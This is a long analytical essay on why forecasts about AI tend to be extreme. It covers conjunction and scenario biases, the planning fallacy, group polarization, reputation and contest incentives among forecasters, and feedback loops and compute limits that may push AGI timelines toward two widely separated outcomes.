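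Suppose someone's support for "AI causes a catastrophe" is 2, and their support for "it doesn't" is 8. They would judge the probability of a catastrophe to be 2/10, or 20%. Reading about engineered pandemics, automated warfare and an AI takeover might raise their support for catastrophe to 5, and the probability to 5/13, or 38%. If they then read a list of ways people might prevent a catastrophe, their support for the alternative might rise to 14, and the probability would fall to 5/19, or 26%. Their estimate could change in these ways even if they already knew everything they read.

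One objection is that people take the experimenter's list as a hint about what is likely. To test this, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate what percentage of couples had that many children. The digit gave no hint about what was likely, but the average percentages for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Other researchers found that listing causes raised the judged probability of medical survival, product failures and trial verdicts. However, Sloman and colleagues (2004) found that a list of untypical cases could make a category seem less likely, so a catalogue of far-fetched disasters may make disaster seem less likely.

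Tetlock found the same effect when he tried to make experts more open-minded. Scenario consultants promise to cure overconfidence by having clients imagine a wider range of futures, and he tested their method on experts thinking about the break-up of Canada and the future of Japan's economy. The Canadian exercise split the possible outcomes into many detailed branches, with different election results, referendum results, economic conditions and levels of bitterness. Before the exercise, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. Afterwards, the average total was 158%, as Caplan reports at Econlib (2006).

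Imagining separate scenarios can distort a forecast. An expert might start with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up, then imagine five kinds of break-up and give each 15%. Break-up now has 75%, and the total is 155%. Scaling everything down to total 100% leaves break-up with 48%, more than double the original figure, although the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

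The exercise did the most harm to the forecasters Tetlock called foxes, who draw on many ideas and whom he had found to be more accurate than hedgehogs, who apply one big theory to everything. According to Collins, the foxes' probabilities added up to 209%. After they corrected the total, their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, adds that the effect was larger for specialists than for experts outside their own field, and larger for scenarios of change than for scenarios in which things stay the same. Specialists can probably invent a convincing path to almost anything in their subject. When Tetlock pointed out the inconsistency, hedgehogs tended to return to their earlier forecasts, while foxes kept some of what they had imagined.

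The finding about accuracy is weaker than the finding about the totals. Tetlock tested the exercise on two topics, and on both it raised the probabilities of changes that didn't happen. But Quebec's voters rejected independence in 1995 by only about one percentage point, and if they had narrowly approved it, the same exercise might have looked farsighted. The total of 158% would be a mistake under either result, because the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%.

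Scenarios can also help people look back. In a talk published by Edge, Tetlock recommends imagining how past events might have gone differently, because it reminds people how uncertain they once were. But LeCompte reports that experts who imagined alternative histories again gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%.

### Best cases

When people forecast their own work, they usually imagine success. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The average prediction was 34 days. The students also predicted how long they would take if everything went as badly as possible, and the average was 49 days. They took about 56 days on average, longer than even their worst-case prediction.

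Buehler and colleagues found that people thought about their plan and neglected how long similar tasks had taken them before. When they did remember earlier delays, they dismissed them as the result of special circumstances. A plan is a particularly misleading scenario because, as *Backward planning* explains, it contains only a few central steps. It omits interruptions such as catching flu or losing a file. Each interruption is unlikely, but so many are possible that some delay is probable.

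Asking people to imagine failure may not make their forecasts less optimistic. In *People Focus on Optimistic Scenarios and Disregard Pessimistic Scenarios* (Newby-Clark, Ross and colleagues, 2000), participants described a pessimistic scenario before predicting when they would finish a task, and their predictions stayed optimistic. In Tetlock's exercise, by contrast, the experts took too many scenarios seriously. Tetlock's experts were observing events they didn't control, while Newby-Clark's participants had plans of their own and could dismiss the bad scenario as something they would avoid.

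Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. This matters for technology forecasts because many of them come from people who are building the technology. An engineer who expects a robot to be ready in two years may be giving a plan rather than the prediction an outside analyst would give. However, the experiments involved tasks lasting days or weeks, and somebody else's work can unexpectedly make research on a new technology succeed, which is much less likely to happen with a thesis.

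### Worst cases

Having something to lose can push forecasts towards the pessimistic end. In *Bracing for Loss*, Shepperd, Findley-Klein and colleagues (2000) told students that a billing error meant some of them would receive an additional bill from their university. Students who were short of money were consistently pessimistic about their chances of getting one, while better-off students were not. Shepperd and colleagues see this pessimism as preparation for bad news, which hurts more when it comes as a surprise.

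Frightening events also come to mind easily. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues asked people which of two causes of death was more common. Students thought tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. The paper suggests that people overestimate dramatic causes of death because newspapers report them more and they are easier to remember. But students generally knew which cause was more common when it killed at least twice as many people as the other.

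Fear may also make people ignore probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) called this probability neglect. When an outcome arouses strong emotions, he argued, people respond to how bad it would be and hardly notice how likely it is. He drew on an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), who asked people how much they would pay to avoid a painful but harmless electric shock. The median answer rose only from $7 for a 1% chance of the shock to $10 for a 99% chance. By contrast, the amount people would pay to avoid losing $20 rose from $1 to $18 for the same change in probability.

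Emotion may not explain the result. Anyone can work out what a 1% chance of losing $20 is worth, but a shock has no obvious price, so people may have been guessing. In a companion experiment, Rottenstreich and Hsee found that people preferred cash to a kiss from a favorite film star when either was certain, but preferred the kiss when the chance was only 1%. But *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), which repeated well-known psychology experiments with thousands of people in many countries, didn't find that reversal, though it didn't repeat the experiment with shocks.

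Even if probability neglect is real, it explains people's reactions better than their forecasts. Someone who pays $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock may accept that the chance is 1%. Similarly, a person may think about almost nothing but AI killing everyone and still believe it probably won't happen.

A related idea, the affect heuristic, does apply to the forecasts themselves. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues argue that people judge risks and benefits partly by how they feel about a thing. Finucane, Slovic and others (2000) gave people information about either the risks or the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were large tended to judge the risks smaller, although they had read nothing about risk. A powerful technology can be both very useful and very dangerous, but someone who judges it by a single feeling tends to expect it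 to be wholly good or wholly bad, and so to leave mixed outcomes out of the forecast.

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) showed that mental images can change a decision even when the stated probability stays the same. They asked psychologists and psychiatrists whether to discharge a patient with a history of mental illness. Of the clinicians who read that such patients had a 20% chance of committing violence, 21% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 41% of those who read that 20 of every 100 such patients would commit violence. The researchers think the second wording made clinicians picture the violent patients. Counting people had reduced errors in the heart attack problem, so a concrete format may help people reason about categories but also frighten them.

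### One path among many

Published scenarios about AI combine most of these effects. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. It describes month by month how an AI company automates its research, and in one of its two endings AI exterminates humanity. The writers' median dates were later than 2027, which was closer to the single year they considered most likely. But readers could easily conclude that they expected these events in 2027.

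If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15% chance and every other year less, 2027 is the natural year to set a story in, but there is an 85% chance that the event happens in another year or never. The story's particular sequence of events has less than a 15% chance. The experiments on conjunctions suggest that readers will nonetheless find the detailed story more believable than a bare statement that AI might soon automate AI research.

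For that reason, such scenarios need careful reading, but they are still worth writing. Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, though they warned against using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. They also noted that a more specific forecast can be more useful even though it is less likely to be right. A forecast that inflation will be between 6% and 9% may help a business more than one of 3% to 12%. Similarly, a scenario that names the month in which a government learns of a dangerous AI system lets officials ask whom they would call and what powers they would have. It also commits its writers to intermediate events that other people can check years before the ending is due.

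Stories that aren't alarming can also be vivid. An investment bubble that bursts and brings down the AI companies, for example, can seem likelier than it is for the same reasons. The claim that AI will change very little is harder to explain this way, because it isn't vivid. Some people who make it may dislike the technology or the companies that sell it, but others may be relying on base rates.

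Officials can plan as if a scenario will happen without believing that it will. For forecasting, Tetlock's results suggest writing down a probability for the outcome before reading or constructing a detailed scenario. If the forecaster's estimate then rises, they can check whether the scenario contained new evidence or only made the outcome easier to picture.

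## The case that groups, audiences and contests favour extreme forecasts

Extreme forecasts may have less to do with how people think than with whom they talk to and what their audience rewards. A forecaster who judges the evidence well may still publish an extreme forecast, because discussion with like-minded colleagues can harden an opinion and a bold prediction can win attention that a cautious one wouldn't. Even if every forecaster were careful and honest, the public would mostly hear from the few whom journalists and employers single out.

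### Talk among the like-minded

When people who lean the same way discuss an issue, they usually end up leaning further. Psychologists call this group polarization. In a classic 1969 experiment, Moscovici and Zavalloni had French students discuss President de Gaulle, whom they already liked, and Americans, whom they already disliked. The discussion strengthened both attitudes. Groups that start out cautious become more cautious, though researchers first thought that groups simply make people more willing to take risks. More than 200 studies have found group polarization, according to *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions* (Brauer, Judd and Gliner, 1995).

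One explanation is that people hear new arguments. Suppose five engineers each know three reasons to expect a technology soon and one reason to expect it late, and no two share a reason. People mostly bring up arguments for the view they hold, so each engineer may leave the meeting with fifteen reasons for "soon" and still only one for "late". The other main explanation is social comparison. People like to be a little further than average in whatever direction their group admires. An engineer who thought she was unusually hopeful, and finds that her colleagues are just as hopeful, has to become more hopeful to stay ahead of them.

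Both explanations have evidence. People become more extreme when they read new arguments without learning what anyone else thinks, and also when they see other people's positions without hearing any arguments. But the explanations lead to opposite predictions about a group that contains two opposed camps. Comparison should move each camp further out and widen the gap between them, whereas arguments should narrow the gap by exposing each camp to points it hadn't considered. *Depolarization of attitudes in groups* describes two experiments with 455 undergraduates in which the gap shrank a great deal. The usual polarization also appeared, but it was small relative to that change. *A Review of Our Research on Group Polarization*, which covers eleven experiments, mostly from West Germany, also finds somewhat more support for the explanation from arguments.

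Brauer and his co-authors suspected that people's opinions also become more extreme when they repeat them. They put 140 students into groups of four who broadly agreed on five political issues, and had them exchange views in pairs for a minute at a time. A fixed schedule controlled how often each student spoke about an issue and, separately, how often they heard about it. Students who had stated their view more often ended up with more extreme views. The effect was larger in groups whose members repeated one another's arguments. A forecaster who defends the same date in a dozen interviews may likewise become more certain of it without having learned anything.

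The best-known study outside the laboratory, described in *What Happened on Deliberation Day* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007), brought together 63 citizens from two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. Each group met with people from its own city to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2010) reports that even the opinions participants gave anonymously became more extreme, which suggests that they were not just exaggerating to please their neighbors. The anonymous opinions also varied much less within each group after the discussions.

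Discussion doesn't always have this effect. The political scientist James Fishkin organizes discussions in which citizens examine evidence on contested issues. Colorado Politics (2026) reports that in one of them, support among Republicans for forcing undocumented immigrants to return home fell from 79% to 40%. Many had worried that the immigrants didn't pay taxes, and changed their minds when they learned that these immigrants do. The Colorado groups were unlikely to learn something that would change their minds, because most members already agreed.

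### Group forecasts

These studies concern political opinions, which cannot be checked against a correct answer. Lamm and Trommsdorff studied forecasts in *Group Influences on Probability Judgments Concerning Social and Political Change*. They asked 46 male students in Mannheim for the probability that each of 14 hopeful statements would be true in the year 2000. One was that all wage earners would work 30 hours a week or less, and another was that Israelis and Arabs would live in peace. A few months later, 33 of the students discussed the statements in groups of three or four and tried to agree on a probability for each. The other 13 answered again on their own.

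Individual members' forecasts were 28 percentage points from 50% both before and after the discussion. The groups' average forecasts were 19 points from 50% before the discussion, and the forecasts they agreed on were 28 points from it.

A group's forecast can become more extreme even if its members, on average, do not. Suppose four people put the chance of an event at 90%, 80%, 70% and 20%. The average forecast is 65%, which is 15 points from 50%, but the individual forecasts are on average 30 points from 50%. If the dissenter changes sides and all four settle on 80%, the group's forecast is now 30 points from 50%, while the members' average distance from 50% is still 30 points.

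So a joint forecast may look bold because it no longer shows the disagreement the group had before its discussion. The study had only nine groups, but it also included students who answered alone, a comparison that many studies of this kind lack. Their second forecasts were about four points less extreme than their first, and they were less confident. Lamm and Trommsdorff suggest that people who have to answer such a question again without new information grow more cautious, while people in a group reassure one another. They also found that the members whom others rated most persuasive changed their own forecasts least.

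A group can be right to become more extreme. Suppose three people start from even odds, and each finds separate evidence that takes them to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their combined evidence gives odds of (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93% chance. But if all three reached 70% by reading the same report, they should stay at 70% after discussing it. Discussion should therefore make people more confident only to the extent that they bring different evidence. People who forecast AI often read the same posts and test the same models, so their agreement should raise confidence less than it would if each had separate evidence.

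### Conviction as relief

Being unsure is unpleasant, and people may escape the feeling by becoming more certain about something else. *Compensatory Conviction in the Face of Personal Uncertainty* (McGregor, Zanna and colleagues, 2001) proposed this explanation. After thinking about a personal dilemma they hadn't resolved, students expressed firmer opinions on unrelated public issues, such as capital punishment, than students in a comparison group. A further experiment suggested that expressing strong convictions made the dilemma weigh less on their minds.

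If this is right, a person who feels anxious about AI might find "we are doomed" or "it's all hype" easier to live with than "nobody knows". It would also explain why extreme forecasts come in opposite directions, since either answer ends the doubt. However, the experiments used small samples by today's standards, and they measured opinions about public issues, not predictions. *Many Labs 4* (Klein and colleagues, 2022) repeated a well-known experiment on a closely related claim, that reminders of death make people defend their worldview more strongly, in many laboratories and failed to reproduce the effect. Compensatory conviction is plausible, but it needs large, independent replications before anyone should rely on it to explain technology forecasts.

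### Protecting a reputation

Economists have worked out what forecasters should do if they care about something other than accuracy. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, compare forecasters who want to seem well informed with forecasters who want to win a contest. In both cases, everybody knows the consensus, and each forecaster also has some private evidence. The honest forecast lies between the two:

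honest forecast = consensus + w × (private evidence − consensus), where w = t / (t + p).

Here t is the reliability of the private evidence and p is the reliability of the consensus, both measured as precision, which is one divided by the variance. Suppose the consensus date for a technology is 2040, a forecaster's own evidence points to 2030, and the two are equally reliable. Then w is ½ and the honest forecast is 2035. Kahneman and Tversky recommended the same kind of correction for thin evidence.

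Suppose the forecaster wants an audience to think she is well informed. If people assume she is honest, they can work backwards from a forecast of 2035 and conclude that her evidence pointed to 2030. When the technology arrives, they will judge her by how close that date was to the actual one. Because she expects the technology in 2035, she expects evidence pointing to 2030 to look five years off. She would rather people believed her evidence pointed to 2035, so she publishes 2037.5, the honest forecast for someone with such evidence. Her forecast then gives her private evidence a weight of only w², or a quarter.

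Concern for reputation therefore pulls forecasts towards the consensus, but only while the audience takes them at face value. Once people know that forecasters shift their numbers this way, they correct for it, so it stops working. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasts then become vague instead of biased. In their simplest example, the forecaster's wish to look good leads her to reveal only whether her evidence points above or below the average, which makes her forecast less useful. Words such as "soon" may survive in technology forecasting for a similar reason, since they show which side a forecaster is on but leave little to check.

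In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the theory in a laboratory, where some participants reported on an uncertain fact and others rated how well informed the reporters were. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the fact was more uncertain. Participants also behaved in two ways that the standard theory doesn't predict, so it explains only part of their behaviour.

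A forecaster gains from staying near the consensus only if the consensus is likely to be roughly right, so the incentive to do so disappears when the consensus contains no information. This matters for new technologies because people who forecast AGI have much less evidence to draw on than economists who forecast next year's growth from decades of figures.

Concern for reputation can even push forecasts away from the consensus. In the basic model, forecasters know no more about their own talent than the audience does. If they do know how good they are, they have an incentive to depart from the consensus on purpose to look talented, because talented forecasters have better evidence and so depart from it more. Ottaviani and Sørensen cite a study in which older economic forecasters strayed further from the consensus than younger ones. This fits the explanation, because older forecasters have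 had longer to learn how good they are, but they may also have less to lose from being wrong.

### Winning a contest

In a contest, the closest forecast wins and the rest get nothing, however far off they are. Suppose 50 people all name the same date, which has a 60% chance of being right, and everyone who names the right date shares the prize equally. Each can expect 60% divided by 50, or 1.2% of the prize. Someone who alone names a date with a 10% chance can expect 10% of it, more than eight times as much. Naming the less likely date is therefore the better choice, even though it loses nine times out of ten.

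Other forecasters will notice and do the same. Suppose there are four such outlying dates with a 10% chance each, and 50 forecasters who all agree on these probabilities. Once 30 name the consensus date and five name each outlying date, nobody gains by switching, because every forecaster expects 2% of the prize. Twenty people are then publishing dates they consider unlikely. An outsider would think the forecasters disagreed deeply, although they all believe the same thing.

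*Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) presents a model of this kind, in which forecasters are paid partly for accuracy and partly for the publicity they bring their employers when they are right. If there are many forecasters and they care only about publicity, the distribution of their published forecasts matches the probabilities they all privately accept, as in the example.

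Ottaviani and Sørensen added private evidence to the contest. With a very large number of contestants, each one now puts a weight of

(√(t² + 4pt) − t) / 2p

on their own evidence, which is always more than the honest weight. The table applies the two economists' formulas to a consensus of 2040 and private evidence that points to 2030.

| Reliability of private evidence, compared with the consensus | Honest forecast | Forecast to protect a reputation, if the audience expects honesty | Forecast to win a contest |
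|---|---|---|---|
| One-third | 2037.5 | 2039.4 | 2035.7 |
| Equal | 2035.0 | 2037.5 | 2033.8 |
| Three times | 2032.5 | 2034.4 | 2032.1 |

Contests distort forecasts most when contestants' private evidence is poor. If a contestant's evidence is a third as reliable as the consensus, their forecast is 4.3 years away from the consensus, when an honest one would be 2.5 years away. If the evidence is three times as reliable, they exaggerate by less than half a year. A contest over a technology that nobody understands well should therefore produce more exaggeration than one over a familiar quantity, as long as there is some consensus to stand out from.

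If forecasters exaggerate, their high forecasts should turn out too high on average and their low ones too low. Ottaviani and Sørensen report that two studies found this pattern strongly. But people who honestly trust thin evidence too much would produce the same pattern, so the pattern can't show whether a forecaster is exaggerating to win or is overconfident.

Laster and his colleagues could separate the two better because they compared forecasters with different incentives. They used 20 years of forecasts of American economic growth from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. Independent forecasting firms, which depend on publicity, departed furthest from the consensus. Forecasters at banks and industrial companies, whose employers use the forecasts themselves, stayed closer to it. The consensus was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, yet many kept departing from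 it. Bolder people may choose to work for independent firms, but even then the market for publicity would still be selecting bold forecasts.

The contest model fits some AI forecasts better than others. Someone who correctly predicts an early date for AGI when most people doubt it will become famous, so forecasters have an incentive to name early dates. Any reward for predicting human extinction has to come before the event, from people who find the forecast interesting or brave, so it doesn't depend on accuracy. In the same model, however, forecasters do best by being honest if the audience commits to judging each of them by the size of their errors, as a well-designed forecasting tournament does.

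### Who becomes famous

People who reward spectacular successes will often reward poor forecasters, even if nobody exaggerates on purpose. Denrell and Fang (2010) argued this in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*. They found that economists in a *Wall Street Journal* survey who had correctly predicted the most extreme outcomes had poor records overall. Two laboratory experiments gave similar results.

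For example, suppose a field has a breakthrough in two years out of 20. One forecaster predicts a breakthrough every year, so he is right in two years and wrong in 18. Another predicts one only when she has good reason to, which happens twice, and she is right once. She is wrong in only two years, one with a false alarm and one with a missed breakthrough. But anyone who counts only the breakthroughs each forecaster predicted will prefer him, because he predicted both and she predicted one.

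A correct extreme forecast need not count against the person who made it. Someone who makes only one such forecast in a career, and gets it right, may well have known something. The result depends on extreme outcomes being rare and on people forgetting the failed predictions. To judge somebody who foresaw a surprising advance in AI, we need to know how many advances they predicted that never came.

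Tetlock's study of expert judgement suggests that the public hears from the wrong experts. The study ran from 1984 to 2003 with 284 people whose work involved political or economic forecasting. Gardner and Tetlock (2011) put the number of predictions at about 28,000 in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*. Other accounts give about 82,000, apparently because they count separately the probabilities for each question's three possible outcomes. The average expert did only slightly better than random guessing, and slightly worse than a simple rule that always predicted more of the same.

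Experts who thought like foxes forecast better than those who thought like hedgehogs. Qualifications, political ideology and access to secret information did not separate the better experts from the worse ones. Hedgehogs, with their one big theory, called outcomes "certain" or "impossible" far more often, and did much worse than random guessing would have. Foxes, who often said "however", did better than chance. According to Collins, when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount Tetlock calculated they should have, and hedgehogs by only 19%.

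In the experts' defence, Collins cites the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that Tetlock asked only hard questions, so nobody could earn easy points by ruling out growth of a million per cent. The experts also did far better than Berkeley undergraduates. But these points apply to foxes and hedgehogs alike, so they don't explain the difference between them.

Tetlock also found that the experts whom the media consulted most tended to forecast worse than their obscure colleagues. Hedgehogs have an advantage on television because one theory and a firm conclusion fit into a short interview. Fame might also make good forecasters overconfident, and the study can't show whether the fame or the overconfidence came first. But its participants were anonymous and the hedgehogs still gave extreme answers, so they probably believed what they said. This is stronger evidence that audiences select extreme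 forecasters than that they lead moderate ones to lie.

Selection does most harm when an audience hears only one forecaster. Collins reports that the average of all the hedgehogs' forecasts was more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, and about as good as the average of the foxes' forecasts. The hedgehogs' extreme errors were in opposite directions and largely cancelled out. A producer who invites one pessimist and one enthusiast could in principle get the same benefit, but only if viewers average the two forecasts instead of picking the one they like.

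### What audiences want

People want forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. Gardner and Tetlock tell a story about Kenneth Arrow, who was an army statistician in the Second World War and later won the Nobel Prize in economics. Arrow found that the army's month-long weather forecasts were worthless and advised his superiors to stop using them. They replied that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

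If customers prefer confident advisers, competition may make advisers more confident than they should be. Radzevick and Moore (2011) tested this in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*. Participants earned money for guessing people's weight from photographs, and could buy advice from one of several advisers. Before choosing, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not what the adviser had guessed. More confident advisers attracted more buyers, and over successive rounds advisers claimed more and more precision. Buyers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but not enough to cancel out the advantage of seeming sure.

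Gaertig and Simmons (2018) found more encouraging results in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* In 11 studies with 4,806 participants, people received advice about uncertain events, such as sports results, and rated it or chose between advisers. They disliked advisers who said they were "not sure", but didn't mind those who gave a probability or a range, or who said one result was more likely than another. Most chose an adviser who expressed uncertainty in these ways over one who expressed certainty.

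The two results conflict less than their titles suggest. Radzevick and Moore's buyers had little to go on except confidence, which is a reasonable clue to knowledge when there is no other. Gaertig and Simmons let participants see the advice itself, and found that participants could tell an adviser who knows the odds from one who has no idea. If so, a forecaster can say "I've studied this, and I put the chance at 30%" without losing the audience. The harder problem may come earlier, when an editor chooses a guest or a headline. Much like Radzevick and Moore's buyers, the editor has to choose before hearing most of the advice.

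### Motives in the AI debate

Forecasters may also bias their forecasts because they want their audience to do something. People in the AI debate attribute this motive to one another more often than any other. Marinovic et al. (2013) include this sort of bias in a single model with reputation and contests.

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's AI research group Google Brain, said that large technology companies were stoking fears of extinction to bring about regulation that would hurt their open-source competitors. Hinton answered that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. A few months earlier, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who invests in AI companies and stands to lose from regulation, had argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* that some of the people who warn about AI make a living from it. Current and former employees of leading AI companies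 made the opposite charge in their open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), arguing that the companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

All of these motives may be real, but they explain too much, because a critic can find one for whatever a forecaster says. An AI company can profit from calling its technology dangerous, which makes it sound powerful, and also from calling it safe, which keeps regulators away.

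A motive makes a forecast less informative, but it doesn't make it false. Suppose you think there is a 30% chance that AGI will arrive within five years, and a company with shares to sell announces that it will. There is a 95% chance that the company would say this if it were true, and a 90% chance if it were false. The announcement multiplies the odds by 95/90, which raises your estimate from 30% to about 31%. That is almost no evidence, but it gives you no reason to go below 30%, as people often do when they notice that a forecaster has an interest. A forecast that goes against the forecaster's interest deserves more attention. If the same company announced that AGI would take longer than five years, the odds would fall by half and your estimate would drop to about 18%.

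Social pressure can also discourage extreme forecasts. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 experts in early 2025 about computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked each expert for the probability that such systems would exist by 2040, and for a guess at the median answer among experts in the same field. The specialists in AI research and policy underestimated how many of their colleagues shared their expectations. On average they guessed a median of 32%, but the actual median was 50%.

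Caviola and Saad suggest that professional pressure may discourage people from voicing short timelines in some settings, which would make those timelines seem rarer than they are. They also suggest that the experts may have believed they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that the survey may have attracted people with unusually short timelines. The seven professional forecasters made the opposite mistake, guessing 30% when their median was 15%, though seven people are too few to show much. The question also concerned conscious machines, and someone who would be embarrassed to predict those by 2040 might be comfortable predicting AGI by then.

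Anonymous surveys offer a more direct test. Economists have run them since 1946, partly because they believe people forecast more honestly when nobody can hold a mistake against them. If AI researchers gave earlier dates anonymously than under their own names, that would be good evidence that their profession was restraining them. Later anonymous dates would suggest that their audience was drawing them towards extreme forecasts.

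## The case that the outcomes themselves may be extreme

An extreme forecast may be accurate if the technology is unlikely to have a moderate outcome. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split causes fewer than one more on average, the reaction dies out. If each causes more than one, the reaction grows until something stops it. Predicting either a fizzle or an explosion is therefore more accurate than predicting something in between. Some forecasters think AI has a similar threshold, and that the conditions for crossing it will last only a few more years.

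### Feedback that fades or runs away

AI is best at programming, cybersecurity and mathematics, which have much in common with AI research, as 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* points out. If AI helps researchers build better AI, the better AI can help them more. 80,000 Hours thinks this loop could fit three to five years of progress into less than one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) predicted that automation would soon raise each leading AI company's effective workforce from thousands to hundreds of thousands.

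A simple calculation shows why such a loop might make a middling result unlikely. Suppose an improvement of size 1 makes possible a further improvement of size r, which makes possible another of size r², and so on. If r is below 1, the improvements add up to 1/(1 − r). The total is 2 if r is 0.5, 5 if r is 0.8, and 20 if r is 0.95. If r is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

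Now suppose a forecaster thinks r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5. They should give a 30% chance to a total between 2 and 5, a 50% chance to a runaway, and only a 20% chance to anything in between. Most of the probability goes to a modest boost or a runaway, even though the forecaster has no extreme opinion about r.

The result depends on r staying constant. If good ideas become harder to find, r may start above 1 and drop below it after a few rounds, which would produce a large but limited speed-up. The philosopher Toby Ord expects something like this. He considers an explosion credible but thinks it probably won't happen (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). Writing code may not be the bottleneck in AI research, since researchers also have to choose which experiments to run and invent new designs. Even if AI learned to do all of that, progress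 could level off as the problems became more complex.

### Growth that cannot last

AI companies have made much of their progress by using ever more computing power. 80,000 Hours estimates that this computing power grows about threefold a year and argues that the growth will probably slow after 2028. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, which already take up about half of its most advanced capacity. Once they take up nearly all of it, growth will depend on new factories, which need machines that only one company, ASML, makes. On a pessimistic estimate, ASML could make only enough machines for world chip production to grow by 20% a year from 2029. If chips also became 30% more efficient each year, computing power would grow by a factor of 1.2 × 1.3, or 1.56, each year. A ninefold increase, which takes two years at the recent rate, would then take about five.

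The supply of researchers can't keep growing at its recent rate either. OpenAI went from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and a few more tenfold increases would exhaust the pool of talent. So either AI becomes good enough to make up for these shortages, or progress slows. 80,000 Hours expects it to become clear which around 2028–2032.

Patel (2025), in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, put the same argument more bluntly: "It's either this decade or bust." He immediately softened this, saying that the chance of AGI is lower in each later year. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that if the exponential continues, it "cannot possibly be more than a few years" before AI is better than people at essentially everything. Anyone who doubts that the trend will continue can accept this statement and still expect AGI much later.

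The limits may be looser than this. A guest on the Dwarkesh Podcast said that Anthropic was earning as much as $50 million per megawatt of computing capacity, which costs $10–15 million. A company with margins like that can outbid other buyers for chips and electricity. But it still has to wait for somebody to build the factories and power plants, so high revenue might shorten the slowdown without preventing it.

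### A median in a year nobody expects

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI gets over these obstacles in time. If it does, the forecaster thinks AGI is equally likely to arrive at any point from the start of 2027 to the start of 2032. Otherwise, the forecaster thinks AGI will have to wait for a new idea or for decades of slower growth, and is equally likely to arrive at any point from 2045 to 2085.

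The forecaster puts half the probability before 2032 and half after 2045. Every date in between is a median, even though the forecaster gives that period no chance. If a journalist asks for a single year and the forecaster answers "2038", that answer will be off by at least six years, and by almost 18 on average.

| Chance of early arrival | Median date | Average date |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2051.7 | 2050.8 |
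| 45% | 2048.6 | 2049.0 |
| 50% | Anywhere from 2032 to 2045 | 2047.3 |
| 55% | 2031.5 | 2045.5 |
| 60% | 2031.2 | 2043.7 |

When the chance of early arrival rises from 45% to 55%, the median date moves 17 years closer, while the average date moves by only three and a half years. To justify that rise in probability, news needs to be only one and a half times as likely if the technology arrives early as if it arrives late. A single toss of the bent coin described earlier provides evidence that strong. Newspapers might report that the forecast had jumped from mid-century to 2031, even though the forecaster had changed their mind only slightly.

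The median can also move when the forecaster learns nothing except that AGI hasn't arrived yet. If it hasn't arrived by the start of 2030, three-fifths of the early period has passed, so the chance of early arrival falls from 50% to 29% and the median moves to 2057. By 2032 the median is 2065. The forecast has moved by at least 20 years, although the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't changed.

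Two-peaked forecasts also need a different correction for weak evidence. Moving an estimate partway back towards the average for comparable technologies could put it in the gap between the peaks. A forecaster who has trusted weak evidence too much should instead move probability from one peak to the other, for example by lowering the chance of early arrival from 70% to 55%.

The example is starker than what its real advocates believe. 80,000 Hours gives about 40% to a fast scenario, 30% to a medium one that arrives before 2036, and 30% to everything else. It says these figures can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day. Patel calls AGI timelines "lognormal", which means a single early peak followed by a long tail. The argument about inputs supports that shape better than two peaks. If the chance of AGI in a given year falls after 2030 and stays low, later years become steadily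 less likely. A second peak requires the chance to rise again, perhaps because someone finds a new approach to AI, and it's hard to know when that would happen.

Even if the probability distribution has only one peak, its median can jump. Suppose the chance of AGI arriving is 8% in each year from 2027 to 2031, if it hasn't arrived already, and 2% a year after that. The median is late 2045. If the early figure is 14% instead of 8%, the median is mid-2031.

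### Likely outcomes and important ones

People may also talk about extreme outcomes because the stakes are high, without thinking them likely. Ord calculates that a 1% chance of human extinction amounts to about 80 million expected deaths, more than died in the Second World War. Someone who accepts this can be 99% sure that humanity will survive and still put more effort into preventing extinction than into anything else.

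Defense planners already prepare for a conflict over Taiwan and for another attack like 9/11 without first agreeing on how probable either is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organization RAND, compares AGI to both.

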